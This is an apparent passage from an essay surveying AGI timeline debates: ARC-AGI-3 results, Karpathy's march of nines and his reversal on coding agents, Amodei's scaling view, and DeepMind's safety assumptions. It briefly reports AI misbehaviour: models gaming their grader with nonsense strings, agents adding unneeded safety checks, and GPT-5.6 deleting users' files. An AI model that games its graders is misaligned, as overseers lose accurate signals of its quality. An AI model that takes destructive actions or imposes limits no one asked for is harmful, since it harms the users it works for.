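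Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, to measure this kind of learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition on the second version, and the best scored 24% on the hidden puzzles. The paper identifies the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a program for a puzzle and repeatedly revises it using feedback on how well it works. Developers can build these loops around existing language models, so Chollet's approach need not replace those models entirely.

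### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, is the closest thing to a public check on Sutskever's claim, because it measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new. According to the blogger ddxgz, it came out in March 2026 and has 135 small game-like environments, some of which its makers keep private. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal.

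People can solve all the environments. To measure how quickly, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle skill. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. A program that tries everything until something works therefore compares badly with people even if it completes the level.

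The early results fitted Sutskever's account very well. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% at the benchmark's launch, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, improved on many other tests but scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on this one.

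ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September the model had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under a second set-up. Under the standard conditions, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the second set-up, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra then needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could complete the games.

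Astra's notes show that it recorded the positions of objects and the rules of each game in its own shorthand, and planned its moves from them. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Astra, a language model, had built a working world model while it played. LeCun can reply that a maze is much easier to describe in code than a kitchen. The result fits Chollet's view better, since Astra learned the game partly by writing programs to explain it.

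ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to an action the same way, while the real world is complex and open-ended. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

Someone who agrees with Sutskever could also argue that Astra may have practised. OpenAI could not train on the private games if they stayed private, but it could have used the public ones and made thousands like them. Astra would then resemble the student with 10,000 hours of practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to research on pretraining, RL and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), which is too general to show whether Astra practised on such games. But practice would not fully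 explain its results, because the player must discover each private game's rules, and doing so in fewer actions than most people is a form of generalisation, however much the player has practised. Still, what Astra learns in a game does not change its weights, so it is not learning in the lasting way that Sutskever has in mind.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November raises the same issue on a larger scale. Claude had no existing proof to memorise, so it had to apply what it had learned to an unsolved problem. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a student who has drilled old competition problems and can do little else. Competition problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours, whereas a mathematician doing research has no guarantee of finding a solution and may spend months on an approach that leads nowhere.

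Sutskever's defenders can reply that mathematics suits current methods unusually well. A proof checker can grade a formal proof automatically, so a model can practise for as long as its developer will pay for the computing power. Patel said in the 2025 interview that models were obviously better than the average person at mathematics and programming, and Sutskever did not dispute it. His complaint was that they generalise far worse than people and need far more examples. A proof doesn't show how many examples the model needed to produce it. So the proofs are strong evidence that models can generalise from solved problems to unsolved ones within mathematics, but weak evidence that they can do so in work without a reliable grader.

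This defence makes the missing ingredient less important than it seemed in 2025. If models without it can prove famous conjectures and learn new games faster than people, much intellectual work may not require it. The example of the two bugs is also dated, since Mollick says simple errors are no longer the main problem. Sutskever's view holds up better for ordinary office work, where models still fell short in Epoch AI's trial.

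An outsider could test that claim without knowing Sutskever's secret. Patel suggested that a new researcher at SSI probably makes a net contribution within six months. A developer could put a model in a similar job, give it the same conversations and corrections as a new colleague, and measure how much its work improved over those months. If the model improved as much as the colleague and could use what it had learned on a different kind of project, Sutskever would be wrong about current methods.

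## Why did Andrej Karpathy say reliable agents would take a decade?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that people should think of an agent as "an employee or an intern" and ask why they don't already give it the work. His answer was that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade, according to the transcript Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

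Karpathy was reacting to claims that 2025 would be the year of agents. He used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but he thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate.

Much of this disagreement comes from how people define an agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he heard the interview. By an agent he means a model that runs tools in a loop until it finishes a job, and coding agents could already do that well. He agreed that an agent able to replace a person and learn on the job would not arrive in 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was "an eternity" for fixing agents' faults, but found the estimate less strange if Karpathy essentially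 meant an AGI.

### What was wrong with agents in October 2025

Karpathy told Patel that agents were not intelligent enough, did not handle images and other media well enough, and could not use a computer the way an office worker does. He said they also could not learn continually.

He had just seen some of these limits himself. That month he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. The project took him a little over a month, and coding agents were of little use. For example, he trained the model on eight GPUs, each of which calculated its own adjustments to the model's weights, and these then had to be combined. Programmers usually use a standard tool for this, and the agents kept steering him back to it even though he had written his own routine. They also added safety checks that he didn't need and used outdated functions.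 He mostly went back to autocomplete, in which a model finishes a line that he has started.

Karpathy concluded that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before", and he told Patel that this was one reason his timelines were longer than other people's. Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will soon take over AI research, which involves writing a lot of code that nobody has written before.

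When Patel asked why he said ten years instead of one or fifty, Karpathy called the estimate an intuition. He had spent about 15 years in the field watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were "tractable" but still difficult, and said that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade".

Karpathy had himself tried to build agents too early. In OpenAI's first years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, for a project called Universe. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it seldom earned a reward to learn from. He now thinks nobody could have made it work before large language models existed, because an agent needs to understand what is on the page before it can learn by trial and error.

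### Many small improvements

Karpathy expected data, chips, software and algorithms all to improve, with no single one dominating, which he summarized as "Everything plus 20%". When Patel suggested that he wasn't expecting any giant paradigm shifts, he replied, "For the most part, yeah." Hassabis, by contrast, counts missing breakthroughs, and Sutskever looks for one missing principle.

Karpathy once tried to measure how much each kind of progress contributes. He rebuilt a network that LeCun made in 1989 to recognise digits. Updating it with algorithms from the following 33 years halved its error, but to improve it further he had to use ten times as much training data and train for much longer.

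Small gains can add up quickly because they multiply. Five separate improvements of 20% make a system about 2.5 times better (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Karpathy later found that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI made in 2019, had fallen by about that factor every year. In a post that Willison quoted in January 2026, Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000 and the cost with nanochat at about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, and both models are transformers.

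Some of the remaining work is research. Karpathy shares Sutskever's complaint about how ordinary RL assigns credit, and DeepSeek's worry that a model will learn to exploit a second model that grades it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Karpathy's example was a nonsense string such as "dhdhdhdh" that the grader scores highly. Models also have trouble writing their own training data. Asked ten times to reflect on the same chapter of a book, a model gives almost the same answer each time, and training on those answers makes the model worse.

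Earlier in the interview, Karpathy said he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in AI and expected more, because they come with "almost surprising regularity". This fits his other remarks if ten years of normal progress include a shift or two. His estimate doesn't depend on when any particular shift arrives.

Mowshowitz doubted that everything has to improve together. He imagined keeping one ingredient, such as the network's design, as it was in GPT-3 and applying modern methods and budgets to the rest. He expected that developers could make up for most weaknesses in one area by spending more on the others, though less efficiently.

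### The march of nines

Karpathy gets many of his intuitions from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 a friend got him a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and it drove perfectly, so he thought the product was very close. In 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished.

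Karpathy explains the delay with what he calls the march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second nine is 99% and the third is 99.9%. He says "every single nine is the same amount of work", and he thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

This is a rule of thumb that he didn't derive from anything. Progress might slow down, partly because the remaining failures get harder to find. If a car fails on one trip in ten, engineers can collect 100 failures from 1,000 trips. If it fails on one trip in 1,000, they need 100,000 trips. Each nine will take the same amount of work only if larger fleets and better tools make up the difference.

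The later nines matter most in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

| Success on each step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
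| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With each added nine, the agent can take on a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

A second illustration uses Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years, or 20 to 30 months per nine. At that rate, an agent that works 90% of the time in a demonstration would take roughly seven to ten years to gain four more nines and reach 99.999%. That agrees well with Karpathy's decade, but he didn't calculate it this way, and the answer depends heavily on how many nines the job requires. Two more would take only three to five years.

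Many jobs can use an agent long before it is that reliable. Karpathy's example is a call centre. He expects AI to take about 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, who might each supervise five AIs. This works because the calls are short and similar, and a person can take over when the AI gets stuck.

### Are agents like cars?

Patel objected to the comparison because developers of self-driving cars spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide. He suggested that putting an agent into a new line of work might be more like taking a finished car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced, because he thought models still had many gaps and developers were not getting "magical generalization" automatically.

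Patel also mentioned the usual explanation for the slow progress of self-driving cars, that a crash can kill someone. Karpathy answered that serious software leaves just as little room for error, because a careless change could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Agents also write code all day, so even a very rare mistake would soon happen.

Karpathy conceded that running another copy of a model is much cheaper than building another car, and that software is far easier to change. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said. This considerably weakens the second illustration. If agents are much easier to improve than cars, each nine should take them less than 20 to 30 months, at least for work done entirely on a computer.

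Self-driving cars have also spread quickly since they became good enough to carry passengers without a driver. Mowshowitz noted that Waymo grew from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Even at the 500,000 a week that forecasters expected by the end of 2025, it would have had only about 0.5% of American taxi rides. Karpathy says the cars are still uneconomical and that remote staff help them more than passengers might think. But ten years after his perfect ride, use of the cars was growing rapidly, and agents could follow the same pattern in less time.

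### What changed in December 2025

Within two months of the interview, Karpathy had handed most of his coding to agents. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December those shares were reversed, he wrote in a January post covered by The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He said agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" and called the shift the biggest change to his programming in about two decades.

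In February he wrote more bluntly that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison quoted. By March he had not written a line of code in months and said he was in a "state of psychosis" as he tried to find out what was possible, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). In May he joined Anthropic to work on automated AI research. He had told Patel in October that he could help at a leading laboratory but doubted that he would "uniquely improve" its work.

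Small gains in reliability compound over long tasks, which may explain why the change felt so sudden. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, someone who watches a single step will hardly notice. On a task of 100 steps, though, the agent goes from failing most of the time to succeeding nine times out of ten. No new idea is necessary for this improvement. Karpathy didn't publish any success rates, however, so nobody can check how much more reliable the agents' individual steps became.

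He never said that agents had become fully reliable. In the January post he advised people to "watch them like a hawk" if the code mattered. The agents no longer made simple syntax errors, but they made subtle mistakes like those of a hasty junior programmer. They adopted wrong assumptions without checking them and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In another thread about the change, he called them "fundamentally stochastic, fallible", as quoted in Futurum Group's *Karpathy’s Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint*.

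By April 2026 he was distinguishing two ways of using agents. In vibe coding, a term he invented, people accept whatever the model writes, which lets more people make software. In what he calls agentic engineering, professionals use agents to work faster without lowering their standards. "You're still responsible for your software just as before," he said at an event held by the investor Sequoia, according to Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. By contrast, someone who hires a good employee can hand over much of that responsibility.

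### Why programming came first

Karpathy had already suggested why agents might improve unevenly. In November 2025 he wrote that a model can become extremely good at a task it can practise. Programming meets the three conditions he gave for such practice: the model can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically.

In April 2026 he used this to explain why people disagreed so much about AI. OpenAI's best coding agent could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base, while the company's free voice mode still got very easy questions wrong. Willison, who quoted Karpathy's post, added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. Karpathy's other explanation was that businesses pay well for coding, so the laboratories put most of their effort into it.

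Tests also help while an agent is working. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of its steps, and tests catch nine out of ten of these errors in time for it to fix them. Only 0.1% of steps then end in an error, which adds a nine to the agent's reliability without any change to the model. Its chance of completing a 100-step task again rises from 37% to 90%.

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, did something like this with Liquid, a piece of software that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. Liquid has 974 tests. Lütke used a version of a system that Karpathy had released to have an agent try about 120 changes and measure their effect. The resulting version ran 53% faster on Liquid's benchmarks. Accountants and consultants have no comparable set of tests for checking whether an agent's advice was good, so part of what Karpathy saw in programming may not carry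 over to their work.

### Has he given up the decade?

Karpathy has clearly reversed his view of coding agents, but when AGI will arrive is a separate question. He still prefers the original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task, including physical work, at least as well as a person. He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that could be done from home, though Mowshowitz estimated that knowledge work accounts for about 75% of economic value. By Karpathy's estimate, an agent that could do every office job would still leave most of the economy's work to people.

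Karpathy's last clear statement about the date seems to be the post he wrote just after the interview. Some people had taken the interview as bad news for the whole industry, and one chief executive joked that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy replied that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI", according to Fortune (2025). He called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than what people said at AI parties in San Francisco. Mowshowitz pointed out that this meant the partygoers expected AGI in one or two years.

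Karpathy gave no new date in what he wrote about coding over the following months. In June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, he wrote that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap" and that he wanted more and more of it. That is a strong statement about programming, and it would fit a shorter timeline for AGI. But people who cite his reversal as evidence that AGI is near are drawing their own conclusion, though a reasonable one, since he had given the weakness of coding agents as a reason for his longer timeline.

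Karpathy likes to estimate the next ten years of AI by looking at the last ten. When Patel asked what networks would look like in 2035, he started from how much they had changed since 2015. Mowshowitz criticised the ten-year timeline for ignoring acceleration. He thought it "rather crazy" to expect the two decades to be similar when investment was much larger and AI was already speeding up its own development. Karpathy answers that engineers have always built tools that help them build better tools, from compilers to search engines, and that AI continues this trend.

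Karpathy's estimate of a decade assumed a roughly steady pace of work. He says that each nine in the march of nines takes the same amount of work, but the nines will come faster if agents do more of that work or companies hire more people to do it. His own experience since December is a reason to doubt that the pace will stay steady.

Other forecasters still disagree widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Karpathy's decade would end in 2035, between those dates. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* the same month that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

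### How reliable agents are in late 2026

Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could when Karpathy gave the interview. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that models complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day and are improving faster than researchers can measure. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

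Whether an agent that can handle day-long tasks is close to matching an employee depends largely on how often it succeeds. The best-known measure of task length, from the evaluator METR, uses tasks that a model completes half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail at any moment. It would complete 90% of tasks that take 73 minutes, 99% of those that take seven minutes, and 99.9% of those that take about 40 seconds.

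Real agents fail less regularly than this calculation assumes. They can notice a mistake and go back, which makes them better at long tasks than it suggests, or misunderstand the instructions and get everything wrong from the start. But the calculation shows how to compare task length with Karpathy's nines. For an agent to add a nine on tasks of a given length, the task length it can manage half the time has to grow tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings. If that length doubled every six months, each nine would take about 20 months, the same as Tesla's faster pace. If it doubled every three months, each nine would take about ten months, and four nines would take a little over three years. So people who expect task length to keep doubling and people who believe in the march of nines can agree on the pattern and disagree only about the speed.

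Agents are still worse at office work than at programming. In Epoch AI's trial, every model missed a standard very close to Karpathy's test of whether anyone would hire an agent. Agents have also been weak at using a screen, but Erdil, who is much more cautious than Kokotajlo, expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam by next year. He also expects it to control robots in simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

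A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage an agent's failures cause. Failing to finish a report and deleting the only copy may each count as one failure on a test, but the deletion can do far more damage. By mid-2026, several people had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files, according to a statement about the investigation that Willison republished. In November, Mowshowitz noted another rise in computer incidents, including some in which AI had overloaded a system.

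People who use agents heavily have learned to tolerate their unreliability. Luu jokes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that an agent will do something that would get a person fired immediately, and his reaction is to start a thousand more of them. The economics make sense: if attempts are cheap and someone can pick out the good ones, an unreliable agent can be worth more than a slow, reliable person. This only works for tasks where a bad attempt does no harm and is easy to recognise.

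A recent attempt to rewrite curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows how much work can remain after agents have done the impressive part of a job. In a little over three weeks, agents converted its 185,000 lines of C code into 340,000 lines of another programming language, Rust. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in a post Willison quoted in November that his team had fixed more than 200 bugs in the original during the same weeks. None of the rewrites had those fixes, and Stenberg, who expected to make another 200 within a month, asked whether the rewrites would keep up.

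## Who says that no large breakthrough is needed?

Karpathy expected about ten years of improvement in many areas, mostly without a giant shift in method. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also think step-by-step improvement will lead to AGI, but they expect it much sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have suggested that AGI is already here.

### Altman's "medium-sized breakthroughs"

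Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to TIME, the company has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had presented o1 less than four months earlier, and Altman called such reasoning models "the next paradigm". He may have thought the last necessary breakthrough had just happened. But *Reflections* also says there is "still so much we don't know", and it doesn't estimate how much research was left.

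Two weeks later, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Altman told people to lower their expectations. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Altman also predicted in his post that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. He was partly right. Coding agents worked well by the end of the year, but nobody had an agent that could replace an employee.

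In early 2026 Altman went further, telling Richard Nieva of Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. I don't think we need a big one", as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

Altman did not say what makes a breakthrough medium-sized. Hassabis measures big breakthroughs against the transformer and AlphaGo, but AlphaGo combined existing methods, so Altman might well call it medium-sized. It is also not clear that "a lot" of medium-sized breakthroughs would take less work than a single big one.

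### Brockman from April to September 2026

Brockman was more definite in a podcast interview of 1 April 2026, which Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He thought the long debate over how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI. We see line of sight."

OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to save computing power for the GPT models. Brockman said Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree", and that OpenAI would continue the research only for robotics. Hassabis and LeCun both think AI needs a world model and think video can help build one. OpenAI was betting that it could reach AGI without prioritizing that work. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", but said a developer has to choose.

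Asked whether AGI had already arrived, Brockman said, "I'm basically like 70-80% there." He thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within a couple of years, though it would "still be jagged", meaning that it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, even if it was far better at some than at others. He called his answer "a little bit" uncertain, and said that people could debate where to draw the line and that he was using his "own personal definition".

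The 70–80% figure is hard to convert into an amount of remaining work. In Karpathy's march of nines, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has not yet reached the first nine, which is 90%. Brockman expected quick progress because, he said, new models in December 2025 went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. His own test was to have AI rebuild a website that had once taken him months. Earlier in 2025 this took about four hours and many prompts, and in December it took one prompt.

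He gave much of the credit to better pretraining, a year after Sutskever had said that pretraining as people knew it would end. Brockman said that OpenAI's next pretrained model, code-named Spud, contained about two years' worth of research, so the company had not simply made its models bigger.

In May he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, with 5 May his second day on the stand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). He now put progress towards AGI at 80%, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, and said that models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". On this account, much of the remaining work is linking models to the software, data and people they need, which does not require a breakthrough.

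OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He suggested that in a few years people would date AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He left it "up to the reader to decide", then said, "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

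A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI ..." Many headlines omitted that he was giving a personal opinion about a term he considered vague.

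Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. That fits the view that scaling is enough. But OpenAI doesn't publish its methods in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale rather than new ideas.

### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given the fullest argument that no large breakthrough is needed. He prefers the term "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a person can, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".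 Except for physical work, this is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. He expects such a model to resemble today's language models but allows that it "might be based on a different architecture".

In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed it. According to the hypothesis, clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, technical conditions that keep the calculations stable, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. Predicting the next token is one such objective, and reaching a goal in RL is another. Amodei therefore sees the move to RL as a continuation of the same approach, whereas other people count it as a breakthrough.

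His evidence is that RL now improves as predictably as pretraining did. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, he says, each tenfold increase in training time raises scores by about the same number of points. If each increase added 10 points, a model that scored 50% would need a thousand times as much training to reach 80%. Further gains can become unaffordable even if the trend stays regular, and Sutskever's admirers expect this to happen with RL.

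Amodei also answers Sutskever's complaint that models resemble a student who has only drilled competition problems. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a much wider sample of the internet and began to generalise. It could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen before. Amodei thinks RL is going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, so he expects the skills to carry over more and more widely.

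If this analogy holds, practising on tasks with automatic grading should also improve models' work on tasks without it, and this can be tested. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" of this kind, but he gave no measurements. Brockman was more cautious. He said OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, and that a poem is much harder to grade than a proof. Developers now have other models grade open-ended work against a list of criteria, so DeepSeek's worry that a model will learn to please its grader applies here too.

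Amodei accepts that models need far more examples than people do and calls this a puzzle, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. A model starts with random weights, while a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. Sutskever would reply that evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming.

### The argument from past progress

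Amodei relies most heavily on AI's past progress. He writes that three years before his essay, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding over to AI. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. He says that public opinion swings between fears that AI is "hitting a wall" and excitement about a new breakthrough, while the underlying improvement stays smooth. If that improvement continues, "which is not certain", he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

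Lockwood, in notes on the essay, objects that scaling is jagged up close and looks smooth only from a distance. He compares Amodei's reading of the scaling laws to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law, a rule about how fast computer chips improve, so that it would still hold. Breakthroughs can also look smooth in hindsight. The reasoning method behind o1 now looks like part of a smooth curve, but somebody first had to make it work. If past progress depended on such discoveries arriving in time, anyone who forecasts that the curve will continue is assuming that more will arrive in time.

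The record also covers only measurable skills, as Amodei himself says. Researchers have measured programming and mathematics for years, but they have much less evidence on how a model improves over six months in the same job, which is where Sutskever and Hassabis expect trouble.

Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident that a country of geniuses would arrive within ten years, by early 2036. He divided the remaining doubt about equally between disasters, such as a war that destroys the chip factories in Taiwan, and tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to three years, between early 2027 and early 2029. In 2024 he had thought it could come in 2026.

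Part of his description has since come true, because Claude has proved famous open conjectures. But models are still worse than people at ordinary office work. Amodei told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," and said that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as possible if Amodei believed his own dates. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to $1 trillion a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, finds that the company's spending doesn't fully match his optimism but accepts his explanation.

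### Does continual learning need a new idea?

Amodei doubts that a large breakthrough is needed. He thinks that the broad knowledge a model gains in training, together with what it learns from the text in its context window, "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses. He is not sure, and allows that there may be gaps. A model can use a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read it at the start of a session.

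Patel replied that programming is unusual because much of what a newcomer has to learn is already in the code. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes, and few jobs have a written record of such things. Amodei thought a model could study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, and ask the staff about the rest.

If that took more text than a context window holds, Amodei would make the window longer. He said this "isn't a research problem" but an engineering one. In a standard transformer, the chips keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, so a window ten times as long needs ten times as much memory for them. Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 10 million or even 100 million tokens. He added that windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but much less since, and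 that users noticed models getting worse as the text got longer. Amodei said this can happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than they later let people use.

Hassabis doubts that a longer context window will be enough, and Amodei described no test at 100 million tokens that could settle the question. Amodei also saw "a good chance" that developers would solve continual learning within one or two years, so even he was not relying entirely on doing without it.

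### What Google DeepMind's safety paper assumes

In April 2025, while Hassabis was still listing missing abilities, a group of his employees published a plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were "highly uncertain" about dates but found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. They had in mind a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

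The paper assumes that the current paradigm will continue. This doesn't contradict Hassabis's estimate of one or two breakthroughs, because the paper defines the paradigm as any approach that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search, and gains efficiency from new algorithms. A successor to the transformer would fit that definition, and so would most of what Hassabis, LeCun and Sutton want. The paper's examples of something outside the paradigm are systems that barely learn at all and computer emulations of human brains.

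Its main evidence is how fast the ingredients of AI have grown. Computation for the largest training runs had increased about fourfold a year since 2010, faster than mobile phone use or solar power grew at their fastest. Better algorithms had also halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.8 every year.

Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies computation by about 1,000, and better algorithms multiply its effect by about 180, for a combined factor of roughly 185,000. Even this forecast depends on researchers steadily finding new ideas for those algorithms, though it looks like just an extension of scaling.

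Shah and colleagues also checked whether anything would stop the growth, relying mostly on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, who examined whether a developer could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. They concluded that electricity, chips, communication delays inside the hardware and a shortage of data would probably not prevent this. They expected enough data because the amount of online text was still growing and developers could add images, video and sound. Sutskever, by contrast, had told the NeurIPS audience four months before the DeepMind paper that data would run out.

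The rest of the case concerns rival approaches. Companies have bought equipment and trained staff for the present methods, investors prefer research that pays off soon, and the researchers knew of no alternative that came close. These are good reasons to expect most of the money to stay with the present methods, but they don't show that it will produce AGI. The paper also acknowledges that rising costs could push some developers to try other approaches.

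One passage by Shah and colleagues comes closer to Sutskever's view. They considered whether a model might reason so powerfully while in use that it changed its own concepts, and with them its goals. They thought this might not happen "without significant architectural innovation", because the design that lets a transformer process a whole text at once also limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence. They left the problem to later research. Since they say people can form new concepts this way, their plan covers a kind of AGI that may lack an important human ability.

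### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

Brockman's remarks about Astra drew objections within days. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He was confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra couldn't. Brockman had pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but Walsh said the test measures only how efficiently a system adapts to something new. He doubted that any single test could establish general intelligence.

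Walsh is probably right if AGI has to match people across the whole range of mental work. His objection is weaker against Brockman's own definition, because Brockman had said in April that the first AGI would be jagged.

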